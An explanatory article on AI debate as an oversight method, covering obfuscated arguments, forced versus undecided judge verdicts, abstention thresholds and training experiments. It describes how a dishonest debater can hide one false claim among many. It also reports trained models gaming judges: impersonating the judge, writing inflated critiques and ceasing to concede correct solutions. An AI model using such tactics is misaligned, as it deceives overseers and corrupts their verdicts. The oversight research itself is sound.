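# Undecided Verdicts in AI Debate: What Happens When the Judge Cannot Settle the Question

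## How a debate reaches a verdict, and why some debates cannot

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer, or even check, unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, and its verdict becomes the reward from which the debaters learn. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), from OpenAI, introduced the method, and later versions have mostly kept its basic structure.

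In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both debaters can be copies of one model (self-play), which keeps them evenly matched. In experiments, researchers usually assign one debater, called honest, to defend the correct answer and the other, called dishonest, to defend a wrong one. These labels describe the assignment, not the model's character.

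A judge who knows less than the debaters may still reach the right verdict, because each debater can supply facts that the judge would have missed. Irving and colleagues (2018) give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. This process depends on the hypothesis that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the hypothesis holds, liars lose on average and training pushes both debaters towards true answers. The 2018 paper treats it as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

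A second example, from the OpenAI team that later tried debate out on people, shows how little the judge may need to check. In Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, which covers work done in late 2019, the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are 8. To support the total, the dishonest debater has to say how many primes lie in each part of the range, and one of those figures must also be wrong. In this case, the dishonest debater claims 5 primes up to 10, and the honest debater says 4. After one more step, they disagree about whether one or two primes lie between 5 and 10. A judge who knows what a prime is can settle that in seconds, and the answer decides the whole debate. Starting from a billion instead of 20 would add only a couple of dozen steps, since each one halves the range.

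With this trick, a judge capable only of quick calculations can in theory get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels, named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. This is evidence that honesty has an advantage, but the game used no words, the debaters could find good moves by brute search, and no argument ran longer than six moves.

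### What the verdict is for

During training, the verdict is a reward, and it matters for what it teaches the policy, the model being trained. After training, the policy can answer without a debate. One wrong verdict among many thousands of training debates may do little harm, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction. But people can also use a debate to settle one particular question, and then the verdict determines whether anyone acts on the answer.

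Some plans use debate in both ways. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an AI research assistant that works inside a sealed datacentre. Debates about its answers and actions continue to supply rewards while it works. When the assistant finishes a research paper, its developers hold a more extensive set of debates about that paper, and they use the paper only if every debate comes out in its favour.

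"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) already allowed for questions too hard to settle. It advised the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and then successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Suppose two debaters have 100 moves to establish who would win a long board game. Alice can say that the game will go on too long to resolve in 100 moves, then play to delay while Bob plays to finish quickly. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that the question was answerable; if he does not, Alice has proved her point. The judge still names a winner, because a debater can defend the claim that the question cannot be settled. The paper also warned that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to claim that nobody can know anything. It nevertheless treated deception as the greater danger: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

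The scheme works only if someone can show that the debate cannot settle the question. The 2019 experiments found a kind of argument for which nobody could show this.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

The OpenAI team used people in place of AI systems. Its debaters argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. Early debates in free text fell well short of that, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention elsewhere. It helped to make the debaters break their arguments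 into claims and contest one claim at a time. Each could also question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who did not know what had been said since, and this made it harder to change the meaning of a word partway through.

One problem remained under the new rules. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the pipes must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could construct an argument that one pipe squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where. Under the team's rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it.

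Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater can often deliberately produce obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument contains an error, but it is built so that neither can find the error. A few bad steps are enough to invalidate the argument, which has far too many steps to search, and the honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

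Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number is not prime, and supplies a proof that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X, chosen so that a factor is about as likely to lie below it as above it, and argues that there is no prime factor less than X and none greater than X, so there are none. One of those two claims must be false. If the honest debater could reliably tell which, she could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do. She can say only that there is an error somewhere in the argument, and the dishonest debater can say the same of her proof.

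Cutting the range into more pieces makes the honest debater's task harder. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post that restates the problem in the language of complexity theory, describes a dishonest debater who divides the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of the claims are false, and the only way to find them is to check every interval. Halving the range worked in the prime-counting debate because the honest debater knew at each step which half held the false figure, but here she would have to guess.

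Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. A judge could learn that proofs about primality tests are relatively easy to check and that factoring is hard. The judge would then treat a failure to find a mistake as some evidence that a primality proof is correct, but as very little evidence when finding the mistake would require factoring. They offered the example as a simplified picture and based their actual case on the physics puzzles.

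### One false claim in a thousand

The same post uses formal logic to show how thoroughly a false claim can be hidden. Write "P ⇒ Q" for "if P then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. He picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle, then asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions must be false (A if A is false, A ⇒ F if A is true), but nobody in the debate knows which.

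He then defends each of these in turn. For A he picks another coin-flip statement B and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. For A ⇒ F he picks C and does the same. That makes four claims, and still only one is false:

| If in fact | the one false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

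The two claims that defend a claim in this way are both true if it is true, and exactly one of them is false if it is false. So if the original claim is false, each new level doubles the number of claims but still contains only one false claim, which is equally likely to be any of them. After ten levels, one of the 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree is false.

A debate that contests one claim at a time follows a single path down this tree. An honest debater who knows the facts can reach the error by making ten correct choices. One who doesn't has to guess ten times, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. If the judge flawlessly checks 20 of the bottom claims at random, his chance of finding the false one is 20 in 1,024, or about 2 per cent. If he starts at even odds on F and assumes that a true F would come with 1,024 true claims, finding all 20 true would raise his confidence in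 F to only about 50.5 per cent. To reach 90 per cent he would have to check about 910 of the 1,024, which would make the debate pointless. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone with the resources to check that many steps could have both debaters write out their arguments in full and look through them for mistakes.

If F is true, the opening pair, A and A ⇒ F, could still contain an error, since A may be false. The debater avoids this by opening with the same form as the lower levels, asserting A ⇒ F and (A ⇒ F) ⇒ F. When F is false, exactly one of these is false and the rest of the argument goes as before. When F is true, both are true, and so are all 1,024 claims at the bottom. The debater can use this opening without knowing whether F is true.

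### Why the transcripts look alike

The judge therefore sees nearly the same thing whether or not the conclusion is right. One debater presents a long, complicated argument and says that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it. The other says that the argument probably contains a flaw, but cannot point to one. Even if the argument is obfuscated, almost every step the judge inspects is correct.

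Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments often have both. First, obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step holding, which was also true of the honest arguments in their physics debates. Each honest tree already contained around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The disagreements at the ends of the branches were so small (nearly 100 per cent against 96 per cent at the widest) that the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to rule for the honest side. Second, obfuscated arguments don't reflect how anyone came to hold the belief. An honest expert's argument often doesn't either, because she knows the answer through experience and has to build a step-by-step case for a layperson afterwards. A reader of the post proposed that the honest debater should open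 a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that she may be unable to explain her grounds to the judge, because they may come from having solved many physics problems and feeling that this way of setting one up will get messy.

It is less clear how general the finding is. The post says that such arguments seem possible for all of the physics questions the team had been studying, but the researchers had selected questions that confused judges, and the people who built the arguments also assessed them. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the planted errors, the reply was "Not systematically". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study with human debaters, describes the physics work as a set of small-scale experiments on tricky questions, meant to explore the limits of debate at its best, which seems fair.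 The logical construction doesn't need this caveat, but it shows only that errors can be hidden this well, not how often a model in training would find the trick. The theory behind the 2018 proposal does not rule out the trick, because it gave the honest debater unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) noted that the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

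This symmetry is the reason to consider a third outcome. Under a forced choice the judge must name a winner in every debate, and a fixed rule for the hard cases will be wrong in one of the two situations. The 2019 rule, under which an argument stands unless the opponent shows a flaw, lets obfuscated arguments through. UK AISI describes much the same rule as standard in classic debate protocols, where a debater who cannot find the flaw loses. The opposite rule rejects sound arguments that are too long to check. A judge who follows no rule and goes by the transcript is close to guessing at random. Barnes and Christiano did not propose a third verdict as the remedy, and they suspected that debate cannot verify many important decisions at all. But once the transcript carries almost no information about who is right, a judge who names a winner is in effect reporting confidence that the judge does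 not have.

### Three things that "undecided" can mean

Suppose that a debater has defended F with the 1,024 claims, and the judge has checked 20 and found that all of them hold. The judge could express its indecision without a separate "undecided" category by reporting a credence, a probability that F is true, of about 50.5 per cent. Irving and colleagues mentioned a payoff that could carry such information, in which the judge gives one debater any score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports similar experiments with a language model as judge. Each debater's reward was the gap between the judge's internal scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser, so both rewards were close to zero when the judge was close to even odds.

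Alternatively, the judge could declare that the debate has no winner. This is an undecided verdict in the strict sense, and the same Anthropic update lists it under "Graceful failures" as a feature of a planned debate programme. Debates may go undecided when neither side has presented a complete and convincing argument, so that the judge need not rule on an obfuscated one. The experiments in that update did not use this option, and the judge always chose between two answers. An undecided verdict also need not mean a credence of one half. A judge may have read two complete cases and found them evenly balanced, or may think F quite likely on general grounds while accepting that nobody has shown it, and only in the second case has the argument gone unchecked.

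The judge could instead record that F has failed. The side making a claim then has to establish it, and loses if it falls short. Arguments that depend on tiny errors lose this way in prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Recording a failure gives the debate a definite result, but somebody reading the results afterwards cannot tell a refuted claim from one that was merely too long to verify. Under the 2019 rule, the same transcript would have been recorded as a win for F.

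### Coverage, accuracy, defaults and stakes

Measuring the performance of a judge that may abstain requires two numbers. Coverage is the share of debates in which the judge gives a definite verdict, and accuracy on decided debates is the share of those verdicts that are correct. If a judge reads 1,000 debates, names a winner in 600 and is right in 570 of them, its coverage is 60 per cent and its accuracy on decided debates is 95 per cent. If it had to guess in the other 400, it would get about 200 right, and its accuracy over the whole set would be 77 per cent. Neither accuracy figure means much without the coverage, since a judge that ruled only on the ten easiest debates might be right every time.

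Developers may leave the 400 undecided debates out of training or give both debaters zero reward for them. Someone who was waiting for an answer may decide not to use it, ask a specialist, or use it anyway. The default rule is whatever people do with an answer or action when its debate ends undecided. Choosing this rule is separate from reaching a verdict, so two developers with identical judges could adopt opposite defaults.

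How much the choice matters depends on the stakes. UK AISI takes its definition from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. In a low-stakes setting, the most damage any single decision can do before the developers retrain the system is small compared with the total value at stake. Only average performance matters in that setting, because retraining can correct errors before they add up to much. The institute argues that its research assistant would qualify, since the datacentre has no outside connection, its operators reset it regularly, and the system is not assumed to be vastly more capable than people. In a high-stakes setting, one error can cause serious harm even if average performance is good. Christiano warned in *Low stakes alignment* that a world in which every individual decision is low-stakes could still be very risky, because things could deteriorate in a thousand tiny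 steps, none of which people understand.

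## The view that the judge should always pick a winner

Experiments that train models through debate usually force the judge to pick a winner, partly for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards its attempts receive, so the model learns nothing from a debate without a verdict unless the developers choose a reward for that outcome. If the judge always names a winner, every debate provides a training signal. Forced choice also keeps the game zero-sum, so the two debaters can never both gain by holding back, and neither can play for a draw. A debater with a weak position might find it much easier to muddy the question until the judge gives up than to win, but under forced choice, muddying the question helps only if it wins the verdict.

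Supporters also argue that a wrong verdict in training does little harm when the stakes are low, because retraining can correct its effects in time. *Low stakes alignment* adds that developers can then train on the decisions that actually come up, without having to foresee the tricky ones. On this view, a few wrong verdicts among many thousands matter little, like occasional errors in a long series of measurements.

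The first of these advantages is smaller than it looks. The judge in the earlier example can settle 600 debates in 1,000 and gets 570 of them right, so correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 540. If the judge guesses in the other 400, it gets about 200 right and 200 wrong, and the margin stays at about 540. If it is right 55 per cent of the time on those debates, the margin grows by 40. So a forced verdict adds useful signal only when the judge does better than chance on debates it would otherwise have left undecided.

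### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

In an early attempt to train debaters and a judge together, Anthropic required the judge to pick one of two answers to each question. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the team cut the possible answers from four to two. Only the debaters, versions of the language model Claude 2, could read the passage. Each wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. Software checked whether their quotations came from the passage, and the judge had instructions to trust only those that passed the check.

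Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A blind judge, which trained on the same questions but saw only the question and the answers, without the arguments, stayed near 67 per cent. The arguments therefore helped the judge, and helped it more as training went on.

We can learn little about forced choice from that result, because the experiment had no judge that could abstain. Most of the gain probably came from training the judge on the correct answers to a separate set of 1,586 questions. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) count the experiment as one that did not show a significant gain from training the debaters.

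When a reader asked why the judge could not abstain, a reply in the comments on Anthropic's update said the main reason was simplicity. It said abstention would be reasonable to add in later work, since a dishonest debater would find it harder to win. But the team saw debate mainly as a method for low-stakes settings, where average performance is what counts, so they thought abstention was less important there.

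### A reward that shrinks near a tie

Anthropic's reward also partly served the purpose of a third verdict, because it gave near-ties little weight. The reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers. Logits are the internal scores that a language model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A 52 per cent and answer B 48 per cent, the reward is ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. At 95 per cent against 5, it is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which is roughly 37 times as large.

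Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, compared this reward with two others on the same kind of reading question. Their judge named a winner and gave a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. Debaters trained on the confidence itself narrowly beat those trained on its logit or its logarithm, which won 42 and 41 per cent of their debates against them. The first two rules treat the same verdicts quite differently:

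| Judge's probability for the winner | Winner's reward, logit difference | Winner's and loser's rewards, judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 and 0.001 |

Either rule makes a near-tie almost neutral between the two sides, which is most of what a developer would want from an undecided verdict in training. But this depends on the judge's confidence being accurate. When Arnesen and colleagues asked an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo for probabilities, its answers were overconfident and clustered near the extremes. They had to fine-tune the model on human judgements of earlier debates before using it. Without that step, training would have rewarded debaters as if the judge were nearly certain in many debates that it had no real means of settling. The logit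 rule makes this problem worse because its rewards keep growing as the judge approaches certainty.

The reward can also be graded without asking the judge to state its confidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a weaker model judge each debate eight times and used the share of votes as the reward. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When the judge is at even odds, the votes will still split six to two or more unevenly in about 29 per cent of debates, but that error favours each side equally often. If the judge falls for the same trick all eight times, however, it awards the full reward to the side that used it, because the vote share measures how consistent the judge is rather than whether it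 is right.

### Errors that average out, and errors that do not

If the judge flips a coin whenever it cannot settle a question, the longer argument might win anywhere between 40 and 60 of 100 such debates. Over 10,000 debates, it would win within about a point of 50 per cent of the time, and the policy would learn nothing about length. If the judge instead gives the longer argument the win 55 per cent of the time, more debates only make the estimate of that bias more precise, and the policy learns to write longer arguments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats these as separate problems, since a protocol can overcome noise in human answers by sampling enough of them but also has to withstand answers that are systematically wrong.

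This matters for the low-stakes argument because *Low stakes alignment* removes only one difficulty, that a system will meet situations unlike those it trained on. The argument still needs outer alignment, a training objective that rates good behaviour above bad. A consistently biased judge does not provide one, and retraining on more of its verdicts will not correct the bias.

Training also tends to exploit any bias the judge has, because the policy writes the arguments that the judge reads. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do research, arguing that optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Anthropic saw a small example before its team began training the judge alongside the debaters. The debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might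 look correct at first glance. Training the judge fixed this, but it required questions with known answers.

The DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides the best evidence for forced choice and a clear example of a lean. Its policy wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and the same model, acting as critic, attacked them before a fixed, weaker judge that had to pick a winner. In the baseline without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed stable through training. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that figure. The gain is modest and comes from one dataset, but the stability is valuable to a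 developer who has no correct answers and cannot tell when to stop training.

The team obtained this result only after limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who describe the work in a post of the same title, report that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and called flaws catastrophic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about this, since they discard everything except the proposer's first answer after training, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. But the reward also trained the critic not to admit when it had found nothing wrong. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so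 early in training, but by the end it rarely did because conceding meant losing.

Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the judge declare a draw. Those preliminary runs did no better than the baseline without a critic, and some did worse. This is weak evidence for forced choice. They mention the result in passing, together with a failed attempt to use critics that did not train, and conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. That conclusion explains the failure of untrained critics better than the failure of draws, and how well draws work may depend on how they are rewarded.

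Training can improve the proposer even when the judge is biased. In Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, sometimes after agreeing with it in an earlier turn. The judge, which had a three-way verdict in these runs, rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy still rose.

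The way the researchers calculated rewards may explain why. They ran eight debates on each problem and scored each of the proposer's attempts against the average of the eight. A judge that accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones is very unfair to the proposer, but correct solutions still tend to score above the average and wrong ones below it. Harshness that affects every attempt equally cancels out, but a preference for long arguments does not, because some of the eight attempts will be longer than others. These were early results, and the published training curves came from a single random seed.

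### Forced verdicts on obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument can easily lead a judge to favour one side. In the earlier example of 1,024 claims, a judge who knows how such arguments work should be only about 50.5 per cent confident in the conclusion after finding 20 claims true. Another judge might expect a false conclusion to rest on many bad steps, say one in ten. If the conclusion were false, the chance of finding 20 sound steps in a row would then be only about 12 per cent (0.9 to the power of 20), so this judge ends up about 89 per cent confident. Under Anthropic's rule, the dishonest debater's reward is then about 2.1, compared with 0.02 from the better-informed judge. The less-informed judge checked the 20 steps correctly and made no arithmetic error, but wrongly assumed that a false argument would contain many bad steps, a mistake that will recur in every debate of this kind.

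The judge's bias can also go the other way. A judge who has learned to distrust long arguments will reject true claims that need them, and training will push the policy toward answers with short defences. The policy can exploit either bias, and running more debates reduces neither.

A forced verdict on these debates would be mere noise only if two conditions held. First, the outcome would have to be independent of anything the debaters control, including the length, confidence and layout of their arguments. Second, a wrong answer with an obfuscated defence would have to earn no more than the right answer would have earned on the same question. The second condition is likely to hold where the right answer has a short defence that the judge can check. The right answer might then win 95 per cent of the time and the obfuscated wrong one 50 per cent, so training favours the right answer even though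 the judge is guessing in half of the cases it sees. Where the right answer also needs an argument too long to check, both win about half the time, so the forced verdicts do no harm on average but give no information about which answer is right.

Defenders of forced choice can reply that a biased judge needs a better debate, not a third verdict, and two studies give this some support. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, giving the proposer a chance to answer the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by choosing among many sampled outputs, and found that extra rounds reduced over-fitting to the judge. But another round helps when a debater knows something the judge has not yet heard, and in a debate over an obfuscated argument the honest debater has nothing more to add.

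Where developers know the correct answers, they can at least check the judge for bias by counting its mistakes in each direction. *When does debate help a weak judge* notes that a debate format can change how readily the judge agrees with the proposer, so a single accuracy figure will not reveal the bias. Two judges who are both right 70 per cent of the time can affect training very differently if one errs equally in both directions and the other errs almost only by accepting long, confident arguments for wrong answers.

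## The view that the judge should be allowed to leave a debate undecided

Letting the judge decline to rule is one way to keep the judge's guesses out of the reward. Sam Bowman (New York University and Anthropic) and Tamera Lanham (Anthropic) drafted the 2023 research agenda that contains the "Graceful failures" provision. Anthropic's update from that autumn describes the rest of the design, in which two debaters and the judge hold one free-flowing conversation about a question with two possible answers. The judge weighs the whole conversation instead of following one contested branch. This should make the process less brittle, but it makes some questions extremely laborious to settle and may put others out of reach. The aim is for the judge to learn anything that a debater "could fully justify to the judge", which leaves out true claims that nobody can fully justify.

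In his December talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said he cared more about answers being right than about having one for every question. He gave the example of asking a model to propose molecules that might treat a new disease, where a tentative, low-confidence answer would be of little use. So he wanted a judge to be able to say 50–50 even when debater A had argued much better than B, if A had not made a comprehensive case. A 50–50 verdict would then mean only that A had not proved the point. Bowman called this favouring precision over recall, which here means accepting low coverage in return for high accuracy on decided debates.

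The false claim F would win under the 2019 rule, but a judge who has found 20 of its 1,024 supporting claims true can now leave the debate undecided, because the other 1,004 remain unchecked.

The judge will also leave many true claims undecided. The prime-counting debate stayed short because the judge accepted every uncontested figure. A judge who demanded a complete case would have to go through about 51 million primes for a range of a billion. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes ruling only on "positive proof" as a worst-case fallback that gives up some of the power of the 2018 game, in which failure to refute a claim counted in its favour. The paper expresses the hope that judges can return towards the stronger rule as the debaters improve and the judges learn how far to trust them.

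Someone in Bowman's audience asked what would happen if both debaters made the same mistake and neither noticed the flaw in a dangerous answer. Bowman replied that the judge must check the sources and the logic, not just who argued better. He said a winning case would often come close to a proof, so debates might become very long and would not work for everything. He still wanted an opponent, because a judge who checked only one side's argument would have to be nearly infallible.

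### Why a dishonest debater would win less often

When the judge must pick a winner, a dishonest debater only has to look slightly better than the honest one. If the judge can abstain, the dishonest debater wins only if the judge finds the dishonest case sufficient and the honest case insufficient. For example, if the judge finds the honest case sufficient 70 per cent of the time and the dishonest one 30 per cent of the time, and the two findings are independent, the dishonest debater wins 9 per cent of the time.

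| | Dishonest case looks sufficient | Dishonest case looks insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest case looks sufficient | 21%: undecided | 49%: honest side wins |
| Honest case looks insufficient | 9%: dishonest side wins | 21%: undecided |

When the judge may abstain, the dishonest side wins 9 per cent of debates, the honest side wins 49 per cent, and 42 per cent stay undecided. If the judge had to settle the undecided debates by tossing a coin, the dishonest side would win 30 per cent and the honest side 70. Abstaining cuts the share of definite verdicts that are wrong from 30 per cent to about 16 per cent (9 out of 58). Each side loses 21 percentage points of wins, which is 70 per cent of the dishonest side's wins but only 30 per cent of the honest side's. Supporters accept the honest side's losses because debate already assumes that honesty has an advantage.

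The honest side leads by 40 points under both rules. As with the 1,000 debates earlier, abstention therefore does not help a training run that depends only on this lead, but it does help anyone who relies on a particular verdict being right.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the two cases look sufficient independently of each other. If both look sufficient in only 10 per cent of debates, the dishonest side wins 20 per cent and a quarter of the definite verdicts are wrong. If both never look sufficient together, the dishonest side wins 30 per cent and the judge never abstains. Both cases may well look sufficient together less often when debaters answer each other, because a trick that makes a false case look complete can also make the true one look flawed. Independence is more plausible when the debaters write without seeing each other's arguments, as they did in Anthropic's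 experiment, although the same judge still reads both.

The rule also depends on the judge noticing that a case is incomplete. The judge who expected one bad step in ten became about 89 per cent confident in F after checking 20 steps, and would probably regard the argument as good enough.

### How sure the judge should be

Engineers faced the same choice when building machines that read characters or sort images. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a machine that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Rejecting more inputs leaves fewer errors among the rest, so the designer has to decide how many rejections to accept for each error avoided.

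Suppose a debate judge scores 1 point for a right verdict, loses *c* points for a wrong one and scores 0 for leaving the debate undecided. A judge who rules with confidence *p* scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the judge should rule only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

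*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule in another form. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention *d*, and the machine should answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − *d*. The two forms agree if *d* is 1/(1 + *c*), so a penalty *c* of 3 corresponds to an abstention loss of 0.25. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the machine only has to determine whether its confidence is above 80 per cent, not whether it is 88 or 96 per cent.

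With two possible answers, a judge's preferred answer always has a probability of at least 50 per cent. If a wrong verdict does exactly as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = 1), the judge therefore never gains by abstaining. The judge who settled 600 debates in 1,000 and got 570 right shows how quickly this changes as errors become more costly:

| Points lost for a wrong verdict | Confidence needed to rule | Total score if it abstains on the other 400 | Total score if it guesses on the other 400 |
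|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 570 | 770 |
| 1 | 50% | 540 | 540 |
| 3 | 75% | 480 | 80 |
| 9 | 90% | 300 | −1,300 |

Much of the disagreement over forced choice is therefore about the value of *c*. Developers can treat it as roughly 1 in low-stakes training, but it may be far higher when someone will act on the answer.

The bar applies to each debate separately, so a judge whose average accuracy is above the bar can still score higher by leaving some debates undecided. Suppose the judge gives 500 of the 600 verdicts with 98 per cent confidence and the other 100 with 80 per cent, and that both figures are accurate. It then gets 490 plus 80, or 570, verdicts right, an average of 95 per cent. With a penalty of 9, the bar is 90 per cent, and dropping the 100 weaker verdicts raises the total score from 300 to 400. With a penalty of 3, the bar is only 75 per cent, and dropping them lowers the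 score from 480 to 460.

Developers may find it hard to say how many right verdicts one wrong verdict is worth. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares this approach with two that don't require that figure. A developer can cap the error rate among definite verdicts and have the judge rule on as many debates as possible, or set a minimum share of debates to rule on and have the judge make as few errors as possible. The paper proves that the best strategy has the same form in all three cases. The judge ranks the debates by its risk of being wrong, rules on those below some cut-off and abstains on those above it. At the cut-off, it may have to choose at random. In the example, a cap of 3 per cent would let the judge rule on all 500 safer debates and about 29 of the other 100, picked at random.

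A developer using a cap or a minimum can use a judge whose stated probabilities are wrong, provided it ranks the debates correctly, because the developer can count the judge's errors on questions with known answers and set the cut-off accordingly. A fixed bar such as 90 per cent doesn't correct for wrong probabilities, because a judge that states 90 per cent confidence will clear it even if it is right only 70 per cent of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In debate, a developer could require more confidence to rule for a proposer than for a critic if tests show that the judge accepts too many wrong answers.

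A judge also needs a reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that most benchmarks encourage language models to guess when unsure, since "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a point. An AI judge trained or selected purely for accuracy would have the same reason to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the bar *t* in the model's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, which is the formula above solved for the penalty. Stating a bar may not be enough, however. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method failed to make models behave differently at different bars, and proposes a new one.

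Chow's theory also assumes that the inputs do not change in response to the rule. That is true of smudged letters read by a machine, but a debater in training gets more reward for any argument that raises the judge's confidence from 85 to 91 per cent. If developers set the confidence threshold using last month's debates, it may therefore let through more errors this month.

### An experiment in which judges could stop at even odds

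*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the closest human test of these ideas. Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein led the work at New York University, with Bowman among their colleagues. They used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension dataset that Anthropic's experiment also used. The questions were about science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Two debaters who had read the story argued before a judge who had not, one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Judges could rarely guess the answer beforehand, and in 91 per cent of the debates their opening probabilities were between 45 and 55 per cent.

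Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns. Each turn allowed up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. After every round the judge commented, asked questions and stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. The judge then either asked for another round or ended the debate, making the last probabilities the verdict. A judge could stop at 50–50, though there was no separate undecided verdict.

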